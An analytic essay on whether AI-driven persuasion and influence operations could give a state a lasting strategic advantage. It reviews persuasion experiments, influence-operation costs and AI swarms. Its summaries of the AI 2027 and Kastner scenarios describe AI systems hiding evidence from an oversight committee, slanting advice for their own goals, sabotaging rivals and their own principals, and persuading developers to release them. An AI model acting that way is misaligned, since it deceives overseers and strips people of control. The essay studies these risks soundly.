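# AI-enabled political influence as a source of national strategic advantage

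## What political influence means as a source of national advantage

States gain power partly by persuading people. A government that wins foreign public support, keeps its own society united and negotiates well gets more of what it wants without using force. AI systems can now debate politics with strangers, and officials in several countries use them to write speeches and prepare briefings. This raises the question of whether a state with better AI than its rivals could get its way more often without force.

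Political effectiveness is a state's ability to get other governments, foreign publics and its own population to act as it wishes without using force. It is broader than soft power, which Nye (2019), in *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited*, defined as the ability to get the outcomes one wants "through attraction and persuasion rather than coercion or payment". Political effectiveness also includes trade concessions and threats of sanctions, which Nye's definition leaves out. Diplomats use these along with argument when negotiating, and an AI adviser could help with any of them.

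A strategic advantage is a lasting gain in a state's power relative to its rivals. A well-run summit does not qualify if its effect is gone by the following year, and neither does an improvement that every rival makes at the same time.

### Useful gains and decisive ones

Much of the writing on AI and national power concerns an advantage far larger than political influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, quotes his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A plainer test is that rivals can no longer resist. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires more concretely that one actor be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while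 it continues to develop its own. Duration matters too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a doctrine in which the leader at some point becomes able to hold its lead indefinitely, or even widen it.

A decisive advantage does not strictly require a war. Pimpale gives the example of an enforceable treaty that sets up a joint international AI project and punishes defectors severely. The countries leading the project would hold a decisive advantage without open violence, though Pimpale expects force to remain in the background in most such cases. A state that could persuade the world to accept such a treaty would have gained that advantage through politics. Pimpale also lists "social engineering", along with drone swarms and cyberweapons, among the routes that might suffice on their own, but does not yet argue for it.

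Political influence is hard to achieve, even for a powerful state. Mateusz points out that the United States was more powerful by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to put or keep the governments it preferred in place. Those were political failures at least as much as military ones. A state that could reliably turn superior power into compliance would have an advantage the United States lacked.

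A wide range of gains fall below the bar but are still worth having. Mateusz describes a state with a privileged bargaining position that still has to compromise. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mitre similarly distinguishes the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" from a systemic shift in the instruments of national power. Political influence looks more like the systemic shift. Slightly better terms in every trade agreement for a decade would be worth a great deal to a state, even though its rivals could still refuse its demands.

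### Four channels

AI could raise a state's political effectiveness by changing opinion among foreign publics. States already attempt this through influence operations, which are organised efforts by a state or its agents, often covert, to change opinion or behaviour in a target society. For instance, Slunkin's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the rating company NewsGuard found ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33 percent of the time. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) gives little reason to expect people to discount arguments from a rival country's AI. Participants in its experiment were reluctant to grant a foreign model human-like trust, but it persuaded them just as well.

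A state can also influence the few people who make decisions in another country, such as ministers and legislators. This is called elite influence, as distinct from influence on the mass public. Kyrgyzstan's prime minister told a forum in 2023 that an AI model had written much of his keynote speech. A foreign state with some control over such a model would have some influence over what a head of government says publicly.

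A state can also try to influence its own population. Observers believe that the Chinese government enlists people to post favourable comments online so that it looks more popular than it is. Burtell and Woodside (2023) expect in *Artificial Influence* that automation will make such campaigns much cheaper. Cohesion at home counts as national power because a divided public makes it harder for a government to keep its promises and carry out its threats.

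The remaining channel is better planning and bargaining by the state itself. Before treaty talks, diplomats could rehearse against a model of the other side, built from its past positions and rhetoric, and see which proposals it rejects. This channel doesn't require anyone abroad to read AI-written text. Slunkin, a former diplomat, forecasts an "enormous advantage" for foreign services that adopt these tools skilfully. He cites real uses of AI in everyday office work, but his examples of better negotiating results are hypothetical.

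### Talking, campaigning and strategy

"Persuasive AI" covers at least three abilities, though the debate often treats them as one. They are persuading one person in conversation, running a campaign across many people, and political strategy, which means knowing whom to approach, when and with what offer.

Conversation is the ability that researchers have measured best. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that AI systems are now more persuasive than expert humans in text. Some writers use the term "superpersuasion" for persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best humans, though it does not imply that anyone can be convinced of anything. In the experiments, the researchers had already done much of the political work by supplying the listeners, the topic and the side to argue, and the listeners stayed for a median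 of 14 minutes.

A campaign has to find its audience and reach them repeatedly, usually while opponents are talking to the same people. Under these conditions, volume may matter more than skill in a single exchange. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that language models let political actors shape attitudes by generating large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without needing elaborate psychological profiles.

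Bostrom listed "strategizing", the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, separately from "social manipulation", according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book. The best-known experiment in this area used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and compete for territory. In 2022, Meta's AI agent Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was a machine. It predicted what the other players intended and fitted its messages to those predictions. An earlier Meta agent had learned a version of the game without negotiation, purely by playing against itself. It beat humans at the two-player form but did extremely poorly among bots that had learned from human games, which suggests that a strategy built for ideal opponents can fail against real people.

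Cicero is evidence that software can combine planning with negotiation, but it is weak evidence about foreign policy because the game it plays has fixed rules, seven known players and an agreed way of winning. A foreign ministry often has to work out who the players are. An AI system can also be good at planning without being good at conversation. One that wrote clumsy prose but could tell a minister which legislators were open to a deal might be more useful to a state than a brilliant chatbot.

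### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the average change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, measured in percentage points against a control group. In the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100. A platform then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI or human persuader, or, as a control, to chat with a chatbot about a non-political subject. Afterwards, everyone rated the stance again. If the control group ended at an average of 50 and the group that talked with the AI persuader at 60, the effect would be ten points.

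Random assignment makes it possible to conclude that the conversation caused people to change their minds. If people chose whether to have the conversation, those already wavering might be more likely to seek it out, and their change of mind would look like the chatbot's effect. Random assignment spreads these people across the groups. The neutral chat addresses a smaller concern, that people change their answers merely because they were asked twice or enjoyed fifteen minutes with a chatbot.

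"Percentage points" has two meanings in this literature. In the example above, the points are steps on a scale of agreement. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also counted how many people supported a policy at all. In its first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of Americans in favour of lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points. A ten-point shift on an agreement scale could move many people from strong to mild opposition without producing one new supporter. Other studies measure different outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 12-point shift on policy issues beside a 40-point rise in the error rate of people whom an AI system was trying to sabotage, but the sizes of these two effects are not comparable.

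Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains after a stated time. When Chen and colleagues followed up with their participants five weeks later, about 5 of the 13 points remained, a persistence of a little under two fifths. The later measurement matters more for a state that wants a lasting gain.

Some evaluations ask raters how persuasive a text seems instead of measuring its effect in an experiment. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on these judgements when it assessed its o1 model in 2024. Earlier research has found that such judgements are usually poor predictors of how much a message changes people's minds.

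### Receiving and accepting

Participants in an experiment are guaranteed to see the message, but people in everyday politics may not. In the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, a person must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. This creates a difficulty for campaigners, because people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at recognising and rejecting the ones that clash with what they already believe.

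Reach is the share of a target population that receives a message or holds a conversation. The total effect is roughly reach multiplied by the effect on each person reached, and it can be very small. Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73, or fewer than one in a hundred, had a real conversation with it. At that rate, showing the advertisements to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation had a lasting effect of five points, as in the survey experiment, about 57,000 votes would change, or roughly one for every 2,300 people who saw the advertisements.

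That could still decide a very close election, but very little else. The calculation assumes, however, that a campaign must persuade people to talk to its chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics, so the companies that run those chatbots don't have to find an audience. The calculation is also of little use for estimating influence over elites, where the targets may be a cabinet of twenty people.

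### The systems themselves

Most of the AI systems in these studies are language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Developers begin with pre-training, which gives the model broad knowledge by training it on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then use post-training to shape how the model behaves or make it better at a task, for instance by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding the outputs they prefer.

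Post-training needs much less computing power than pre-training, and it can be used to train a model directly for persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which models became more persuasive after researchers trained them on whether the user was convinced. Partly for such reasons, some developers and regulators require extra safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold.

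An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the hardware can then run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and decides who may use the model and for what. A state gains little strategic advantage over its rivals from an open-weight model, because they can download it too.

People who agree on these terms still disagree about how AI will affect the balance of power between states. Some think AI with political skill far beyond any human's could give one state a decisive advantage. *AI 2027* describes this possibility in a scenario, which is a detailed story of one possible future, written to test assumptions rather than to state probabilities as a forecast does. Others hold that cheap influence at scale already matters, even if the individual messages are ordinary. Sceptics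 expect the effects on national power to stay small, because people have limited attention and their opinions tend to drift back to where they were. Others care less about campaigns than about who controls the AI systems that people consult every day.

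## The view that superhuman political skill could be decisive

The boldest claims about AI and political power come from people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. If such a system were as good at politics as at physics, the state that controlled it might get other governments to agree to things they would otherwise refuse. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of this idea. The book lists six abilities that would help an AI system gain power over the world, including "social manipulation", which covers rhetoric and modelling how people think. A system that excelled at it could recruit human supporters and persuade states to adopt a course of action. If its developers had confined it to an isolated computer, it might also persuade them to let it out.

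Bostrom calls these abilities superpowers, but according to *Superintelligence 8*, an ability counts as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI system could out-argue every living politician and still not meet this standard, because parties, foreign ministries and intelligence services can work together against it and use their own AI.

Bostrom thinks an AI system that is good enough at improving AI could build whatever skills it lacks, including empathy and political acumen, so political skill would not require a separate breakthrough. Many people imagine a very intelligent computer as a brilliant but awkward engineer, and so find it hard to see why it would be good at politics. Bostrom thinks this picture may fit the early stages, when the system's main strength is programming.

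The reading guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis takes Bostrom to be saying that a superintelligence would compare to us as we compare to a mouse, and asks what follows if the comparison is more like that of an elephant to a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain, but mice don't do what elephants want. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three different senses, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable on a single scale. Bostrom concedes that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, so he lists tasks instead. But listing "persuade a government" as a task doesn't show that any amount of intelligence is enough to do it.

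Bostrom also gives politics a fairly minor role. He says an AI might win by hijacking political processes, but that this could be needlessly slow compared with building its own machines. In his account, persuasion matters most early on, while the AI still depends on people for hardware and money.

### Charisma and the bell curve

Scott Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, makes a more direct case for superhuman persuasion. He argues that charisma is a normal human skill. Some people are probably better at it because they learn more from each social encounter, and an AI system could do the same. Alexander finds it odd to expect a machine that can invent starships but can't handle a conversation. Even if AI persuasion never exceeded the best human level, one system could combine Bill Clinton's charm with Otto von Bismarck's statecraft.

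Alexander doesn't expect charisma to top out at Clinton's level, and compares him with the sprinter Usain Bolt to explain why. Both are at the far end of a bell curve, a distribution in which most people are close to the average and people become much rarer with each standard deviation away from it. About one person in a billion is more than six standard deviations above average, so a world of eight billion people should contain a handful of them, and Alexander places Clinton and Bolt at roughly this level. With ten times as many people, the best would probably be about a third of a standard deviation better still, so the human record depends on how many people there are. If there were a hard limit just above Bolt's speed, many good runners would be bunched up against it. They aren't, and the actual limit, the speed of light, is more than ten million times his personal best. Alexander thinks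 it would be a crazy coincidence if the limit on charisma fell exactly at Clinton.

This is a good argument that persuasive skill can exceed what any human has reached, and the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI out-persuades experts in text supports it. But it doesn't establish how far skill can rise or how much a further increase would be worth. Charisma, unlike running speed, has no natural unit, so nobody knows what two more standard deviations of it would do to an audience. A persuader, unlike a sprinter such as Bolt, also depends on listeners, who may have good reasons to refuse. In 1994, for example, Clinton could not get his health-care plan through a Congress that his own party controlled.

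The gains measured so far are modest. *AI Companion Piece* quotes Hackenburg's summary of an earlier set of experiments, in which each tenfold increase in a model's scale added 1.6 percentage points of persuasive effect. Post-training added 3.5 points, and tailoring the message to the individual added less than one. If the trend for scale held, a thousandfold increase would add about five points. More capable systems might break the trend, but the participants in these experiments had agreed to talk and had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas a diplomat defending a border claim has instructions from home and a career to protect. The more persuasive models were also less accurate, which would seriously handicap them as advisers.

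Alexander would probably accept much of this. He worries that readers will think he means godlike hypnosis, when he means persuasive skill perhaps one to three steps beyond Steve Jobs's, and he says that he and his co-authors only "weakly" predicted that superpersuasion is possible. But he still expects that whoever controls a superpersuasive AI will have unprecedented political power. The bell curve alone can't support that conclusion, which also requires an explanation of how the skill reaches the people who make decisions and gets them to act.

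### The political plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives such an account in the form of a scenario. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, hands more and more of its research to its own AI systems and advances quickly towards superintelligence. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind. The political story begins in June 2027, when Agent-3, one of OpenBrain's numbered generations of AI, starts suggesting how the company should manage its relationship with the government. People are wary of deferring to it at first, but become less so as its short-term advice keeps turning out well.

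In August the White House grasps how fast AI is improving. Defence officials start to take seriously some dangers that were hypothetical a year earlier, such as AI that undermines nuclear deterrence or leaves an opponent defenceless against hacking. They also wonder whether AI could run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies can. Nobody in the story settles that question, and the American government never appears to run such a campaign.

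The only foreign propaganda in the scenario comes from countries that are behind in AI. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. Chinese and Russian bots, which have tried for years to turn Americans against AI, help to feed the backlash. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. By then the United States has the most capable AI in the world, but it is losing the diplomatic argument. Agent-4 specialises in AI research, so this isn't evidence against political superintelligence, but it does suggest that, in the scenario, a lead in AI doesn't automatically bring influence.

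In the November chapter of *AI 2027*, titled "Superhuman Politicking", the new Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, partly because it can read OpenBrain's internal messages and emails. A committee of company and government representatives now oversees the project. Agent-5 can tell what evidence would make the committee halt its work and ensures that none appears, while evidence that it deserves more freedom soon appears. *AI 2027* notes that this persuasion isn't particularly difficult, because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine and because China is close behind.

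By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can speak to Agent-5 through a charismatic video avatar, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. It slants its advice to suit its own ends and trades favours, for instance by telling one official what a certain senator would want in return for support. Within a few months it will be a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who would find it very hard to work without it.

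This scenario requires surprisingly little of the AI for a story about superhuman politics, since the main result is that the United States continues a race it was already running. A reader commenting on Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a later scenario from the same group, put the chance of that outcome at more than one in ten even without any manipulation by AI.

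### Trust and access

*AI 2027* limits its claim in a note on superpersuasion. It deliberately avoids saying that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything. The note treats it as uncertain whether a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country just by typing, so nothing like that happens in the story. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and corporate politics, but does them extremely well. The note adds that the plot would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and concludes that the story, if anything, understates what superhuman persuasion could do.

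It also means that much of Agent-5's influence comes from something other than persuasive skill. Washington already has thousands of lobbyists, and they don't run the government. Unlike Agent-5, a lobbyist can't spend hours every day with most of the cabinet, and officials usually know who is paying. Agent-5 also gives better and faster advice than anyone else, so the people it misleads have good reasons to keep listening. The case for trusting it is plausible, and many of them already believed it. They also have voters, jobs and China to worry about.

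An AI system with this kind of access would be dangerous even without exceptional persuasive skill. This makes the scenario more plausible, since it doesn't depend on an unproven ability. But it is also weaker evidence that persuasive skill itself could be decisive, because a more persuasive system without the access would have achieved much less.

### Influence at home and influence on rivals

The scenario has two endings. In the racing ending, the one described so far, the United States gains nothing from Agent-5's political success, because the AI is persuading its own government for its own purposes. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The following year the two countries celebrate a peace agreement that their AI systems proposed, but the agreement is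 a bargain between the AI systems and serves neither country. Bostrom anticipated this difficulty. He thought that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the power would lie more immediately in the system itself.

A state could benefit only if its AI reliably served it and had a way to influence people abroad. The AI could gain influence in Washington by advising officials, but it would have little such access in a rival capital. Chinese leaders would be reckless to take daily advice from an American system, and in *AI 2027* they have their own. Allied and neutral governments might be more open to such advice. In the scenario, the White House gives some of its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3 to build goodwill, but they are outraged when they learn that they have seen only obsolete models.

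The racing ending comes closest to depicting a decisive political advantage over a rival in November 2027. By then, China's leader understands that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States "easily cause regime change in China". He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, but the American president refuses. The ending never explains how the AI would bring down the Chinese government. Alexander also gives little detail, writing that a country could "maybe" use superintelligence for a bloodless regime change.

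The concessions would have been a large gain without the use of force, so they count as political influence. But no AI talked China's leader into offering them. He offers them because he is afraid of what American AI might do, and because his own country's safety researchers have shown him evidence that AI could turn on its makers. A state could get the same offer with an AI that was superb at hacking and weapons design but had no political skill.

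In the other ending, in which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and humans stay in control, the Chinese government does fall. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the Communist Party's own AI sabotages the party's efforts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, planned by the superintelligences on both sides. Here too, access explains much of the outcome, because the party had come to depend on a system that turned against it.

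In a footnote to the scenario, Kastner suggests a route that relies more on persuasion. A superintelligent AI might shape the information that reaches people in China and coordinate a mass movement against the Communist Party, leaving the country in turmoil and easier to influence. The suggestion follows a list of more physical methods, including drone strikes on data centres and defences against nuclear missiles. Unless the Chinese AI had changed sides, it would be working with the censors against such a movement. To succeed, the American AI would have to be far better than the Chinese one, not just people.

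### A chief executive with a loyal AI

Kastner mainly describes how a single person could gain power at home. In this version of the story, OpenBrain's chief executive secretly has the company's systems trained to be loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next.

The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, while nobody else can reliably check what those goals are. Kastner admits some tension between these two assumptions. The scenario also assumes that one company and one country are well ahead of the rest, and that the chief executive wants power badly enough to take the chance. Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind both scenarios, put the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 percent, provided that AI does not take over first.

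Much of what follows is political. When members of the oversight committee consider taking more power, the AI scares them off by exaggerating the risks. It lobbies the government to merge the country's computing power into a single project, which sidelines OpenBrain's American competitors. It advises every ambitious person in the country on speeches and strategy, but gives its best advice to the chief executive and his allies, and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also runs or writes the code for the algorithms of most social media sites, and makes stories that flatter him slightly more prominent. A politician close to the chief executive wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers, until foreign diplomats negotiate with him first.

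One commenter thought this far too easy, guessing that such subtle interference could raise the chief executive's odds by no more than a factor of ten, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The commenter doubted that TikTok, despite its influence over what people watch, could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power, because the losing side would have noticed. When others pointed out that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics, the commenter agreed that an AI like that would probably succeed. The exchange shows that the conclusion follows if one assumes enough political skill, but it does not resolve the commenter's doubt that lesser skill would be enough.

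Kastner tentatively replied that an AI with only the political skill of the best humans might have "a big shot" at success if it also knew what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. The chief executive's starting position matters too, since he is already powerful and might rise some way through luck and ordinary political talent.

This argument is stronger than the one from charisma because it relies on things software clearly can do. A human political adviser has one set of contacts and a limited memory, and competes with other advisers. An AI system used by most of the government could draw on all of its conversations at once and give each person advice that fitted the same plan. Another commenter compared this to an army of a million robots, which could win a land war even if each robot fought only as well as a human expert. The comparison is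 limited because the robots could fight on a million fronts, whereas a million copies of an AI adviser would still have to share the attention of 535 members of Congress. Extra copies would therefore help much more with research and planning than with getting members to listen.

Another comment under *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* points out that plenty of research shows how to nudge large groups of people, but not how to get particular individuals to do particular things. Kastner's plot depends on directing individuals at nearly every step.

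Even complete success at home does not eliminate China as a rival in this scenario. China has a weaker superintelligence of its own and negotiates over how to divide the Earth and space into spheres of influence. The American gains abroad are more limited and easier to believe. The United States shares some of its new medicines and technology with other countries, and the AI supplies well-chosen messages to go with them. Together these help win acceptance for a rule that whoever reaches a part of space first may claim it. The rule would be enormously valuable to the United States, but persuasion is only part of the reason other governments accept it, since they also get medicines and technology they want.

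### Exclusive access to political strategy

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought that Kastner draws on heavily, explains why such a plot would need an AI that others don't have. The paper is concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, including persuasion and strategic planning. If everyone had access to such AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use the same abilities to keep the group in check.

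Forethought doubts that access will stay so even. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading AI projects, and a project that automates its own research might widen its lead over competitors. Governments might also merge projects for security. Within a project, a chief executive or head of state could demand unrestricted use of systems too dangerous to release. They could use AI to build alliances, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on their power, while keeping a plausible excuse for each step.

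In Forethought's example of an executive coup, a head of state wins landslide elections using perfectly calibrated messages. But he also puts the population under surveillance, brings selective lawsuits against his opponents, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power so he can declare an emergency. Political skill helps him use powers he already has as head of state. He would have no such powers over another country, so Forethought's case for a coup at home doesn't automatically extend to foreign policy. Its route to power abroad is indirect: rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others, and whoever had seized that country would inherit its position.

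The argument about exclusive access does carry over, however. A foreign minister whose own AI is nearly as good can have it check an offer, look for the motive behind it and draft a reply. An American AI might still be the better negotiator, but it would no longer be dealing with unaided humans. The size of the lead therefore matters as much as the capability of the leader's AI, and the scenarios that end in one actor's triumph assume a comfortable lead. Kastner says that it becomes harder for one group to act alone if several teams stay close together. A later scenario from the same organisation, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has no dominant company. It puts two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, because several companies appeared to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

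## The view that cheap influence at scale already matters

Many people worry about AI and political influence without expecting superhuman politicians. They point out that influence operations used to need many skilled people, and that ordinary language models can now do much of that work. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake social media accounts from St Petersburg, had a team of about 400 during the 2016 American election. At its height, the team published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

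Operating abroad also takes people who know the local language and culture. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes an earlier Pentagon report, in which Chinese military researchers complain that their forces lack such staff.

*The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023) explains that operators could run crude automated accounts cheaply, but more convincing accounts required more human labour. Marcellino and his co-authors expect AI to replace most of that labour, so that an operation can grow without a proportional rise in costs.

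A language model can save an influence operation money even if most of its drafts are unusable. If a worker can check a draft in a quarter of the time it takes to write one, the operation breaks even when one draft in four is usable, ignoring the small fee for running the model. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) arrived at about the same threshold using wage and output figures from the Internet Research Agency, and found that savings could approach millions of dollars. Labour was still the largest cost, because people had to read the drafts. Models have improved much since then, so operators today should have fewer drafts to check for each usable one.

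Some evidence also comes from practice. *Generative propaganda* compares the output of a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

### What language models can take over

Fluency in foreign languages is the most obvious gain. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024), in *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, report that Chinese military institutions have spent years on translation research, and conclude that China could now target almost any country. The gain is probably smaller for languages with little text online, because models have less to learn from. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) raises this problem for African languages, where it could hamper defenders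 as well as attackers.

Language models can also maintain many false identities at once. Older automated accounts were easy to spot because they posted the same text repeatedly. A model given a fictional person's biography and earlier posts can write as that person for months, using the right regional slang and giving opinions about the local football team, and it need only mention politics occasionally. Marcellino and colleagues therefore think the main advance is in making the messenger, rather than the message, more plausible.

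People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers campaigns that exploit this effect by using AI to reword a message for each account, instead of copying and pasting it as older campaigns did. With rewording, many plausible messengers can make the same claim without appearing to repeat one another.

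These chatbot accounts can also respond to objections and continue the conversation the next day, which a poster or television advertisement can't do. Their operators can test messages quickly by showing two versions to similar groups and keeping the one that gets the better response. However, they mostly see clicks, likes and replies. A message that did better on those measures may have done so only because it annoyed people, and the operators would need a survey with a control group to find out whether it changed anyone's mind.

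Planning is the least developed of these uses. Marcellino and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models could already plan a course of action, try it and revise it, and suggested that they might eventually manage whole networks of accounts. Models that did this would replace an operation's managers as well as its writers.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Daniel Kokotajlo anticipated much of this more than four years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post he labelled as speculation, he considered what would happen if technology for changing minds improved faster than people's defences against it. Some of the tools he described already existed in a weak form, such as audience-analysis software and feeds that choose what people read. He also imagined chatbots trained to persuade, and "coaches" that would tell a human persuader what to say next.

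Kokotajlo thought persuasion could be improved a lot. Some ways of persuading people work only if they fit the audience closely, and no human has enough conversations to discover them, but software that learned from millions of conversations might. Even a software coach that made requests 30 percent more likely to succeed would matter a lot.

Kokotajlo worried mainly about ideologies. A movement could use persuasion tools to protect its own members against rival ideas and to recruit outsiders. The balance between movements might stay the same if all had equally good tools, but *Persuasion Tools* predicts uneven access, because bigger movements have more money and data, and the tools get better with use. Kokotajlo expected this to leave fewer and stronger ideologies, each with fewer internal splits. He also suggested that democracies might be at a major disadvantage against autocracies, partly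 because methods of dividing a society would improve along with methods of persuading it. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a similar danger, in which ideologies pass from person to person with little change and authoritarian rule becomes more stable.

Stronger ideologies could also damage collective reasoning, a society's ability to notice its problems and solve them together. Kokotajlo thought this would raise the risk of wars and revolutions and make AI itself harder to govern. He considered it possible but unlikely that giving all sides excellent tools for arguing would help the side that is right win more often, because two decades of widespread internet use didn't seem to have had that effect. This was his impression, and he gave no measurements to support it.

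He expected progress to be gradual and slow, however, and defences to improve too, so that the overall shift "isn't huge". He gave only a 5 percent chance that persuasion tools would matter more than the problem of aligning AI with human goals. His argument about uneven access looks weaker now that anyone can download a capable open-weight model, but it still applies to data and to control of the large platforms, which remain concentrated.

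### Swarms and false consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) give a more recent and more alarmed version of this view in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

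Schroeder and his co-authors are especially concerned that a swarm could fake a consensus. People judge what is normal, and partly what is true, by what others seem to think. This often works well because when many people guess independently, their errors tend to cancel out, and the average can be better than an expert's guess. But a thousand accounts run by one operator provide only one independent opinion. If the accounts appear to come from opposing political camps, their agreement looks even more convincing.

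A swarm of thousands of fake accounts could also harass a politician or journalist with abuse that looks spontaneous and changes as the target responds. The target may leave public life before anyone establishes that the accounts are fake.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on platforms continuing to reward coordinated posting, and that people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on professional journalism. There is also little evidence of swarms in actual use. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, though their components were advancing rapidly.

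The Internet Research Agency's human-run operation in 2016 is an awkward precedent for this argument. On Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite the operation to illustrate the limits of human operators, which AI could help overcome. But more posts and faster testing might not have helped if most users had no interest in following such accounts.

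### Volume or psychology

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to tailor their messages to the beliefs and culture of each community. Olejnik puts much less weight on tailoring, which added little in the experiments he cites. AI became less persuasive when researchers told it to avoid factual claims. The amount of information it packed into a conversation mattered most, explaining 44 percent of the persuasive impact, though the claims only had to sound plausible.

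If Olejnik is right, a state could run a persuasive system cheaply on its own computers, without psychological profiles. He thinks that giving each account a well-designed persona matters more than which model it uses. If so, many governments and private groups could run capable operations.

However, this argument uses "volume" in two senses. The experiments varied how many claims people encountered in a conversation they had agreed to have. They didn't test whether public opinion in a country changes when a government publishes a million more posts. A dense argument may persuade someone who is already listening, while extra posts mostly compete with each other for attention. The findings support Olejnik's point about psychological profiling better than his prediction of industrial-scale influence.

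### Officials' warnings and Chinese doctrine

Discussing leaked files from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, former US National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone told reporters in August 2025 that propagandists could now develop and deliver material with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) notes that the American government was cutting back its work against foreign influence campaigns at the time. Brett Goldstein, a former defence official who spoke alongside Nakasone, described the files as evidence of a new level of "gray zone conflict" (hostile acts short of war), according to Defense One (2025).

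The Washington Times (2024) quotes an American intelligence official who was more cautious than Nakasone, calling AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Both could be right, because Nakasone's remark is about what operators can produce and distribute, not what they achieve with it.

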